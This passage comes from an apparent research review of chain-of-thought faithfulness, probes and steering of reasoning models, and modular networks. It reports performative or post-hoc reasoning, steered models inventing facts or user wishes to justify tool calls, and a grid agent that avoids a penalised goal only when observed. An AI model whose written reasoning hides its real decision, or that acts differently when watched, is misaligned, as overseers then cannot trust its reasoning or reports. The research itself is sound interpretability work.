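The measure compares slopes, so R1's 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of its text is for show, and the measure would be zero even if the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the reader throughout. It also depends on the reader, because a reader that waits for an explicit conclusion makes the text look more performative. Still, R1's two values differ by a very large amount. The difference is smaller for GPT-OSS, so hard questions do not guarantee genuine reasoning.

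The probe detected MMLU answers later in smaller versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, than in the full model, probably because the smaller models have to work out some answers that the full model can recall. The type of task also matters. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to write less performative text, reports starting values of 0.006 for school mathematics, 0.267 for programming and 0.527 for tool use.

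### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model can write reasoning steps for show, its expressions of doubt could be for show too. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark the steps at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. For backtracking alone, the figures were 0.1% and 0.3%.

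The researchers conclude that turning points usually reflect real uncertainty. This is plausible, but the difference is only about twofold, and the confident responses may come from easier questions that leave less to reconsider. The timing is also unclear. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often shortly after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the jumps. The pattern also changed with the length of the window the researchers used.

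A single example is more persuasive. R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's reading switched to another option, so the answer the probe had read earlier was not final.

Stopping the text once the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold can also save computation. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU, R1 kept 97% of its normal accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The team reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with accuracy close to normal. Much of the text is therefore unnecessary for getting the answer, especially on MMLU, though skipping it loses the occasional late correction.

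### Decisions before the first written step

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's decision can be read before its reasoning starts. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and a list of software tools, and the models had to decide whether to call one. The researchers applied a simple probe to the activations just before the first token of reasoning.

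The team scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored over 90% for both models on both benchmarks. The score dropped when the models had written about 5% of their reasoning, then recovered to almost 100% by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final one in over 80% of cases, so the written reasoning may have changed some decisions.

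Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, using the difference in average activations between cases where the models called one and cases where they didn't. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, each based on 100 requests.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
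|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models, acting as judges, agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call. They judged that in 53 of these, Qwen had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

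The steering result is weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems. The direction comes from activations before the reasoning, but the team added it while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote, so it could have changed the reasoning text or the final choice instead of an early decision. This is more likely given that, on When2Call, the same steering induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning only followed an early decision, removing it should have made little difference. A cleaner test would add the direction only at the last token of the prompt.

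In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar experiments with yes-or-no questions on five small models that had no special training in reasoning. On the same scale, probes applied before the text scored 99% or more at predicting whether a model would find an anachronism in a sentence, but only 69% to 88% on logical deduction. Writing helped most on logical deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. As in the comparison between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, early answers were harder to find where the model needed the text.

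Steering changed more answers than random pushes of the same size. Sometimes a steered model made up a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow, which suggests that steering can bypass the written argument. But Cox and colleagues also steered at every token, including the answer. The method rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

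They also edited the written reasoning instead of the activations. Replacing it with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, although those answers could be read almost perfectly from the activations beforehand. A model may therefore not need its written reasoning to reach an answer, but still change that answer when the reasoning supports a different one.

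### When the probe reads the next word

A chain of thought often contains several candidate answers before its conclusion. If the model is about to write "It can't be Bob", its activations must contain something that will produce "Bob". A probe could detect this and seem to have found the model's answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), using puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases, against a baseline of 23.4%. A similar probe identified the final answer in 22.1% of cases, barely above its baseline of 18.6%.

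They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. A probe's output at that point may therefore have little to do with the final answer.

This does not overturn the MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han, Kim and Jeon used a similar attention probe on Qwen3-8B and MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next option. It could read the final answer well even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

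Because of this objection, a successful answer probe needs a second probe for the next candidate as a control. The objection is less of a problem for the tool-use study, where the reading is taken before the model writes any text and the next words begin the reasoning rather than the tool call.

### Answers that come and go

A model may be able to answer correctly before it writes any steps but not after it has written a few. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 add numbers of four or six digits. Dalton interrupted the text after each step and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy was often high before the text began, fell sharply after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. In every condition, at most 18.8% of runs were correct at the halfway point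 and at every later point.

Part of the dip may come from the interruption, because a model that has just added the tens column may give that partial result as its answer. The measure also counts only correct answers, so a run that settled early on a wrong answer is never counted as settled. But Dalton found more direct evidence that a model can follow the written steps to a wrong answer even when it can reach the correct one without them. On ten problems, both the first and last versions of the model answered correctly without any reasoning. When Dalton gave them a complete chain of thought with a wrong result, the first version repeated the error in all ten cases and the last version in seven.

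This means that an early answer in *Reasoning Theater* counts as a decision only if it also persists. The 215 responses in which the probe stayed above 90% throughout (41% of R1's MMLU responses in that analysis) come closest to this standard. Even for these responses, the evidence is the probe's reading rather than the model's own preference.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured that preference directly. At each token, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with "yes" or "no":

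δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The model counted as committed once one answer was ahead by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and stayed ahead until the model wrote it. When Qwen3-4B judged whether the sum of four numbers was even, it committed about 17 tokens before its answer, which came at token 43 on average. When it compared two sums, it committed almost at the start, 31 tokens before an answer at about token 37. Preferences can therefore settle early or late even in very similar tasks. The model also committed to wrong answers.

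On longer problems, the answer often settles in a single step. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence, using only cases where the reasoning had helped. In gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's. Models often tried out other answers and dropped them before the jump. They kept checking and questioning the result afterwards, but this had little effect on the answer. Backtracking may therefore influence the answer before the jump but mostly not after it.

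Other studies place the change elsewhere. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that in mathematics and logic, probes can read the final answer mainly near the end of the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps stop influencing the answer between 70% and 100% of the way through.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, seem to contradict the idea that reasoning is more genuine where it is more useful. They checked at each step whether the model internally favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, and agreement tended to be lower where writing out the steps helped more. However, the text counted as having reached the answer as soon as the answer appeared, even as one candidate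 among several, so low agreement could also mean that the text mentions an answer before the model favours it.

### The position of the answer in the text

Researchers also test which steps matter by corrupting them and checking whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed that such tests can mislead when the text ends with a line like "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solutions to school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the line that states the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the original drop came from the model copying the stated answer, not from errors in the calculation.

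Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. But when the models wrote their own solutions, they settled on an answer early in less than 5% of cases. So a model can work through the steps when writing a solution even if it skips them and takes the stated answer when reading one.

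This objection doesn't affect the probe results in *Reasoning Theater*, which don't depend on corrupted text, but it weakens some of the evidence on both sides of the argument. The models that gave up correct answers in Cox and Dalton's experiments may have copied a stated conclusion without following the bad reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also tested corruption by altering 20% of the numbers either before or after the jump in confidence. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they altered the earlier numbers and in 95% when they altered the later ones. But the earlier numbers may have included the answer itself, and when they altered the later numbers, the model could still see all the earlier text unchanged.

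Garcia recommends first checking whether the model can answer from the question alone, then noting where the text states the answer, and finally corrupting every part of the text.

### Whether an early answer is a habit

An answer that comes before the reasoning can still depend on a goal, though it may look like a habit because it is fast and the text seems to play no part in it. The model may have recalled a fact, which it can use for many purposes. For example, if the user asks for a wrong option, a model that knows the right one can avoid it. The model may also have computed the answer in its activations, as Leela does when it looks ahead within a single pass. In Dalton's experiments, the first and last versions of Olmo 3 got 99% and 98% of a set of two- and four-digit additions right without writing any steps, so language models can probably do this for simple sums.

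The remaining possibility is a learned response to a familiar kind of request. This is the only possibility that resembles a habit, and only if the response persists when the goal changes. The early tool-use decisions have not met that condition. They depend on which tools are available, and Qwen correctly declined to play "Baby Shark" without steering.

A long chain of thought can follow a fixed pattern. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a model that was told explicitly that its puzzle was not the well-known Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated the statement as a typo and wrote out the familiar solution. This is habit-like because a learned procedure overrode the current instruction. The written steps were part of that procedure and did not correct it.

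Switching reasoning on also does not reliably make a model more responsive to its instructions. In the translation experiments of *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), prompts supplied a meaning for a word, and some of them told the model to ignore it. When told to ignore the meaning, GPT-5.5 still used it in 29% of cases with reasoning off, but in none with reasoning on. Two Qwen3 models changed in the opposite direction, using the supplied meaning on almost every trial with reasoning on.

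None of these studies devalued an outcome, but the tool-use experiment could be adapted to do so. Researchers would tell the model, in words it has been shown to understand, that a tool's results are now useless, and then send a request that normally leads to a call. If the early reading drops before the model writes anything, the early decision already reflects the goal. If the reading still favours a call but the model chooses differently after writing out its reasoning, the early response is habit-like and the written reasoning corrects it. If the model makes the call anyway and invents a reason, it is behaving much like the overtrained rat. Running it again without the written reasoning would then show whether the text helped sustain the response.

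## Separating reasoning operations from the choice of when to use them

Most of a reasoning model's written steps fall into a few types, such as restating the question, calculating, checking a result or backtracking. A model that never checks its results may be unable to check, or it may be able to check but fail to do so at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that the second case is the usual one. They think a base model, which has only learned to predict text, can already carry out these operations, and that further training mostly teaches it when to use them.

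Their method is a constructive form of model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. They add a few small parts to the base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's advantage this recovers.

### Turning one operation up or down

The same team had already tested single operations in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). They used three models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and had GPT-4o label the passages in which these models backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. They computed a steering direction for each operation from differences in average activations. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The directions for uncertainty and example testing likewise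 increased those behaviors when added and reduced them when subtracted.

This is good evidence that one direction can control how often an operation appears. The team did not measure whether the models carried out the extra operations well, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. The directions for uncertainty and backtracking also overlapped somewhat.

A related experiment complicates the idea that base models can already backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived a backtracking direction from a base model's activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations caused backtracking about as reliably as adding the reasoning model's own direction, but neither direction caused backtracking in the base model. The base model therefore represents something related to backtracking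 but doesn't use it to backtrack. For this reason, Venhoff and colleagues search for directions that do work in the base model instead of averaging activations.

### Building the hybrid

To get a list of operations, they first collected 430,122 sentences of written reasoning, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of directions, but these had only 5 to 15, so each direction had to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model then named the types from examples. Most names describe operations, such as "Listing Given Data", though a few describe a subject, such as "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

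To check whether the types depended on the random starting weights, the team trained the same autoencoder five times. On average, 93.3% of the directions in one run had a match in another, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders. They counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.7. That threshold may be too low, because they also report that different directions within one autoencoder tend to have similarities near 1. Comparing mismatched pairs across runs would show how often unrelated directions pass it.

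The next step is to fit one vector for each type. The base model reads a solution by the reasoning model and predicts each next token. Where its prediction is wrong, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activity and picks the strongest type, c. Training then adjusts the vector V for that type, and a small network that sets its strength α, to make the base model predict the right token:

h′ = h + α(h, c)·V

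Here h is the base model's activity at one layer and h′ is the activity after steering. The base model's own weights never change.

When the hybrid solves a new problem, both models read the text so far. In one example, the hybrid had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a certain kind of quadratic. The correct answer is 17, but the hybrid had just written that the maximum was 1. To illustrate the next step with invented probabilities, suppose the base model gives "Therefore" 60% and "However" 20%, while the reasoning model rates "However" most likely. Because the models' most likely tokens differ, the autoencoder picks a type of operation from the reasoning model's activity. The small network sets the strength, and the hybrid adds the vector for that operation to the base model's activity. If "However" now has 55% and "Therefore" 25%, the base model writes "However".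 Both models then read the longer text, and if their most likely next tokens match, the base model writes that token without steering.

The actual hybrid did continue with "However", wrote that its result was an underestimate, tried other values and reached 17. On its own, the base model got the problem wrong.

### Nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

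recovery = (hybrid − base)/(reasoning model − base)

If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the recovery is 75%.

They tested nine pairs on mathematics problems. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained with reinforcement learning. Four were trained on demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained both ways. The table shows how the hybrids steered on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

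| Reasoning model | Training | Types of operation | Tokens steered | Most common type (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 10 | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 10 | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 10 | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 15 | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
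| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Demonstrations | 15 | 12.0% | Prompts to oneself, such as "let me think" (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Demonstrations | 15 | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Demonstrations | 5 | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Demonstrations | 15 | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 10 | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%) |

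The hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For the models trained on demonstrations, they recovered an average of 11% if QwQ is included and about 8.5% without it.

However, the high recovery provides little evidence about checking and backtracking, because none of the types found in the ORZ models involves either. The models trained on demonstrations do have types such as "Self-Checking". The successful hybrids mostly switched on operations for calculating, planning the next step and stating the answer.

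### What the reasoning model contributes

The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, so the base model is not reasoning by itself. In the first version of the paper, Venhoff and colleagues argued that 15 vectors could not contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but their timing also carries information. With 15 types of vector and 12% of tokens steered, the pattern of steering can carry up to about one bit per token, or 500 bits over a 500-token solution, and an answer like 17 takes only a few bits. The hybrid may not even need to receive the answer, because a disagreement between the two models already hints that the base model is about to make a mistake.

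A few well-placed tokens can close the gap without any vectors. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team let a base model write solutions to competition problems but took the next token from a version trained by reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. Inserting the base model's choices at about 5% of positions lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%.

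These results support the idea that reinforcement learning improves a small number of decisions. They also make it less clear that the hybrid's vectors activate whole reasoning operations, because the vectors might only make the base model more likely to produce the right next token. A useful control would be to insert the reasoning model's own token wherever the hybrid steers, and compare the resulting score with the hybrid's.

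The first version of the hybrid included controls, using QwQ on MATH500. The base model scored 63.4%, QwQ 86.4% and the hybrid 84.4%. That hybrid also had a general vector, fitted to whole solutions instead of one type of operation, which alone raised the score to 76.8%. Adding the fitted vectors for randomly chosen types gave 77.8%, and replacing the fitted vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Choosing the right operation and having the right vector for it therefore each added about 7 percentage points, but more than half of the hybrid's gain over the base model came from the general vector. The revised method fits only the vectors for each type and their strengths, so its breakdown may differ.

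The prompts may also have inflated the gap in the revised experiments. The team told the reasoning models to reason step by step but gave the base models and hybrids only the question, so that the prompt would not induce reasoning. A better prompt might therefore have closed some of the gap that the hybrids closed. In the ORZ-0.5B pair, for example, 28% of the steered tokens on MATH500 were classed as "Answer Declarations". Testing the base models with the same instruction would settle this.

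All three test sets contained only mathematics problems, in which calculating and writing out steps are useful almost everywhere. It is unclear whether the approach would work for a legal argument or a long programming task, where it may be harder to tell which operation comes next.

### Learning when and learning how

A more controlled experiment suggests that reinforcement learning teaches both reasoning operations and when to use them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols so that a small Qwen model could not rely on what it already knew. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, which is easiest to work out forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to work out backwards. The researchers trained models on demonstrations of one or both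 methods, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

The model that had seen both methods initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it quickly learned when to use each method. A model that had seen only the backward method also improved on problems suited to that method, from 38.9% to 96.0%. It had no other method to choose, so it must have become better at carrying out that one. On the other problems its accuracy stayed at about 12%, and no model discovered a method it had not been shown.

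So the title of Venhoff and colleagues' paper oversimplifies. Reinforcement learning can improve an operation as well as the choice of when to use it, at least when the training problems are harder than the earlier ones. A hybrid may have a high recovery yet lack this kind of improvement if its test problems don't require it.

### A different division from habit and goal

The hybrid separates reasoning operations from the control of when to use them, and neither part is a habit system or a planner. A model might check a calculation because it predicts that the check will catch an error, or because training reinforced checking after every long calculation. The operation is the same in both cases, so the difference between habitual and goal-directed checking must be in the control.

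The hybrid doesn't show where that control is, because it uses the whole reasoning model to provide it. In Leela, researchers could at least trace the rejection of a winning move to the last layers. In the reasoning model, they would have to find the activity that determines when an operation starts, and change that activity without changing the operation itself.

Researchers could then test for a habit by making an operation worthless. For example, they might tell the model that a reliable program has already verified its arithmetic and that it will lose points for further checks. If the model understood this but kept checking, and its activity still selected the checking operation, the control would be habit-like. None of these studies ran such a test.

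### Why training might decide whether a model comes apart

ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B have the same architecture and started from base models of the same family, so the architecture alone wouldn't show which is easier to rebuild from operations and timing. Their training plausibly explains the difference. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own solutions and strengthens the ones that succeed, so it mostly works with steps the model already takes some of the time. Training on demonstrations makes the model copy another model's text word by word, including steps it would rarely take by itself.

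The Qwen Pilot Team's measurements fit this explanation. The base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning made nearly identical predictions at more than 83% or more than 98% of positions, depending on the reinforcement learning method. Where they differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. Training on demonstrations changed the predictions at many more positions. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast inside the network, citing work by Park and colleagues in which training on demonstrations brought many new attention heads into use, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

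Models that can switch their written thinking on or off provide further evidence that training reuses existing abilities. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studies models trained further with thinking switched off. This training shifted the models towards their thinking mode, and reversing the shift removed 42% to 79% of the improvement. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by intervening on weights, activations and attention heads. Both modes use the same weights, so training one can draw on the other, and switching thinking off does not isolate a separate system.

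However, the low recovery for models trained on demonstrations may partly reflect the method. The first version of the hybrid recovered 58% and 57% of the gap on MATH500 for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in this group, and 91% for QwQ. The revised averages are far lower, although the reasoning models are the same. The revision changed the prompts, the vectors and the way the hybrid sets their strength, so recovery depends on these choices. The team also fitted the vectors to reasoning cut off at 2,048 tokens. Models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 tend to write at length, so the fitting data may have included few late checks and corrections. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, most of the steering went into restating the problem.

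The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of model family and the source of the demonstrations. All four models trained by reinforcement learning belong to one family, and all the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, whose style differs from that of the base models. A fairer test would train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning and a second copy on solutions written by the first. If the hybrid recovered much less of the second copy's advantage over the base model than of the first's, the training method would be the likely cause.

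## Networks trained or divided to have separate modules

If training affects how easily a model can be divided into parts, researchers may be able to train a network to form separate modules. They can also use a general rule to divide a network that has already been trained. Both approaches are useful when no designer has labelled a habit part and a planning part, and when a network is too large for the hand inspection that found the path channels in the Sokoban network. But the resulting modules need not correspond to different ways of making decisions.

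### A penalty on long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron in a small network a position on a plane and made long connections costly. While the network learned to earn rewards, training also reduced

λ·Σ ln[(d − d₀)·|w| + 1]

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, d₀ is an offset that adjusts how much length matters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When d − d₀ is 1, the penalty is 1.10 for one weight of 2 and 1.39 for two weights of 1, so training favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. Raising d − d₀ from 1 to 3 doubles the penalty for a single weight of 1. The procedure also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this lowered the penalty.

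The agents moved around small grids. In one task, they had to reach the correct one of two keys. In another, they had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The last task was a three-dimensional version of this, which added forward and backward moves to left, right, up and down. As the penalty grew, the networks separated into visible clusters.

Soligo and colleagues found the clusters automatically by adapting the Louvain algorithm, which groups the nodes of a graph so that connections within groups are stronger than expected by chance. The standard algorithm works poorly on neural networks because each input connects to many neurons and connections run only between neighbouring layers. They therefore grouped the other neurons first, then assigned each input to the group it connected to most strongly. They then merged neighbouring groups as long as this improved the sum of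 two scores. One score was isolation, the share of a group's total connection weight that stays inside the group. The other measured how well the groups matched a second grouping, based on which neurons tend to be active together.

They then changed each module's parameters and watched the agent over 10,000 episodes. Setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it, mostly stopped movement along one axis. In the three-dimensional task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the modules separated less cleanly, and disabling one reduced left and right moves by only 42%. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way along an axis instead of not moving along it.

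At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 0.8% in the key task, 11.4% in the flat obstacle task and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one. Training took 17% longer on average, but the final networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

These modules do not separate habits from goal-directed actions. In the key task, both modules used the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty was. A habit module should not depend on that input. The modules probably correspond to the axes of movement because the horizontal distance to the goal determines whether to go left or right, so the wiring with the lowest penalty keeps that input close to the outputs for those moves. A habit of going left and a plan to go left would use much the same inputs and produce the same output, so this penalty would tend to place them close together.

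The wiring can still show what information a policy uses. The agent that the team trained to play Pong formed a single module with a strong connection to the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a good substitute for the ball's, but the agent would have struggled against an opponent that played differently.

### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

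A connection penalty leaves it to training to determine what each module does. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets the designer decide. Ordinary training measures the error in the network's output and sends a correction backwards through every connection that contributed. Gradient routing blocks or weakens this correction in some places, depending on the example. For a layer with activity h, it uses

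output = m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the correction. The output equals h whatever the value of m, so the network makes its prediction as usual. With m at 1, the weights that produced h learn from the example, and with m at 0 they do not.

To confine knowledge of viruses to one region, a designer can set m to 1 inside that region and 0 in the corresponding places outside it whenever the training text is about viruses. What the network learns from that text then accumulates in the region, and deleting the region removes that knowledge.

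The method can work even when the designer labels only some of the relevant text, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. For example, the region might learn from labelled text to supply 0.9 of a signal that should be 1. Because the region is also active on unlabelled text about viruses, the remaining error there is only 0.1, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. This effect is absent from an alternative design that sends labelled and unlabelled text through separate modules. In an experiment with children's stories, that design removed the unwanted knowledge only when the researchers had labelled every relevant story.

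The largest test used a language model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 words related to virology. The team deleted the region, briefly retrained the model on ordinary text, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two texts on hazardous biology. The model's prediction error remained 0.182 above its original level on hazardous biology texts and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 words, the increase on hazardous biology texts was still 0.171, so the deletion had removed more than knowledge of those words.

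The reinforcement learning experiment is more relevant to habits and goals. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and each episode ended when it reached either one or after 32 steps. The designers wanted it to reach the diamond, but the training procedure had information about which one it had reached in only some episodes. The agent had advance information about which squares were under observation.

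The agent's network had a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that weighted their outputs. When the agent reached an observed square, only the module for that square learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour it. In unobserved episodes, every part learned as usual. After training, the researchers steered the agent by shutting off the ghost module and relying on the diamond module.

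With 5% of squares under observation, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. It still performed reasonably well at 1%. An agent trained with an ordinary penalty for observed visits to the ghost learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to it when unobserved and nearby. An agent that learned only from observed episodes failed to learn the task when observation was scarce.

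The two modules correspond to two outcomes, so removing the ghost module stops the system from pursuing one of them. Either module could still have learned fixed reactions to the grid or a way of computing routes, and the experiment did not test which it had learned. The method also requires the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself, and Cloud and colleagues warn that it will not always do so.

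### Experts with assigned subjects

Later work has used labels to give the parts of a language model different roles. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, copied every layer of a small model four times and called the copies the language, logic, social and world experts, after networks in the human brain. A router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

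Training had three stages. First, GPT-4o labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked examples with an expert, and each expert learned from the tokens assigned to it. Next, the team froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples without these labels, and the experts largely kept their separate roles.

The team then removed one expert at a time. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert reduced performance on most tests. Some groups of questions depended on several experts at once.

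The modules reduced performance only slightly. The version with a 3-billion-parameter base scored 57.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 58.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 51.6% for a four-expert model without assigned roles. On a broad knowledge test, the three models scored 45.4%, 48.6% and 45.2%, respectively. The team has not shown that the method works on larger base models.

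Labels like "logic" and "social" depend largely on subject matter rather than the kind of thinking involved. Most of the examples for the logic expert came from mathematics, logic and physics problems, and most of those for the social expert came from texts about irony, emotions and other people's beliefs. The logic expert would therefore handle both recalling that 7 × 8 is 56 and working out a long proof, and the social expert would handle both an automatic "you're welcome" and a carefully planned apology.

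Some models develop similar divisions without being trained to have them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most and replaced their activity with activity from a version of the problem with a different answer. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Replacing the activity of the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on the remaining domains. Replacing the activity of the reasoning neurons had little effect on language tasks, so the result is a double dissociation, but between subject areas rather than between habit-like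 and goal-directed processes.

Whether a group of components counts as a module can also depend on the measurement. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts with no assigned roles. For each of six subjects, they removed the 16 experts most specific to that subject. A group counted as a module if removing it damaged its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged every other subject at most a third as much as its own.

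Only the Arabic group passed the strictest version of the test. Removing it raised the prediction error by 1.80 on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on any other language. Spanish looked separate on one collection of texts but not on another. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning, though these figures come from small samples. The group did look separate when the team instead measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions.

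These results don't necessarily contradict the finding about neurons. Salomone and colleagues chose experts by how often the model used them, which poorly predicted whether removing them would affect only one subject. The team that studied neurons chose much smaller units by their estimated effect on the answer.

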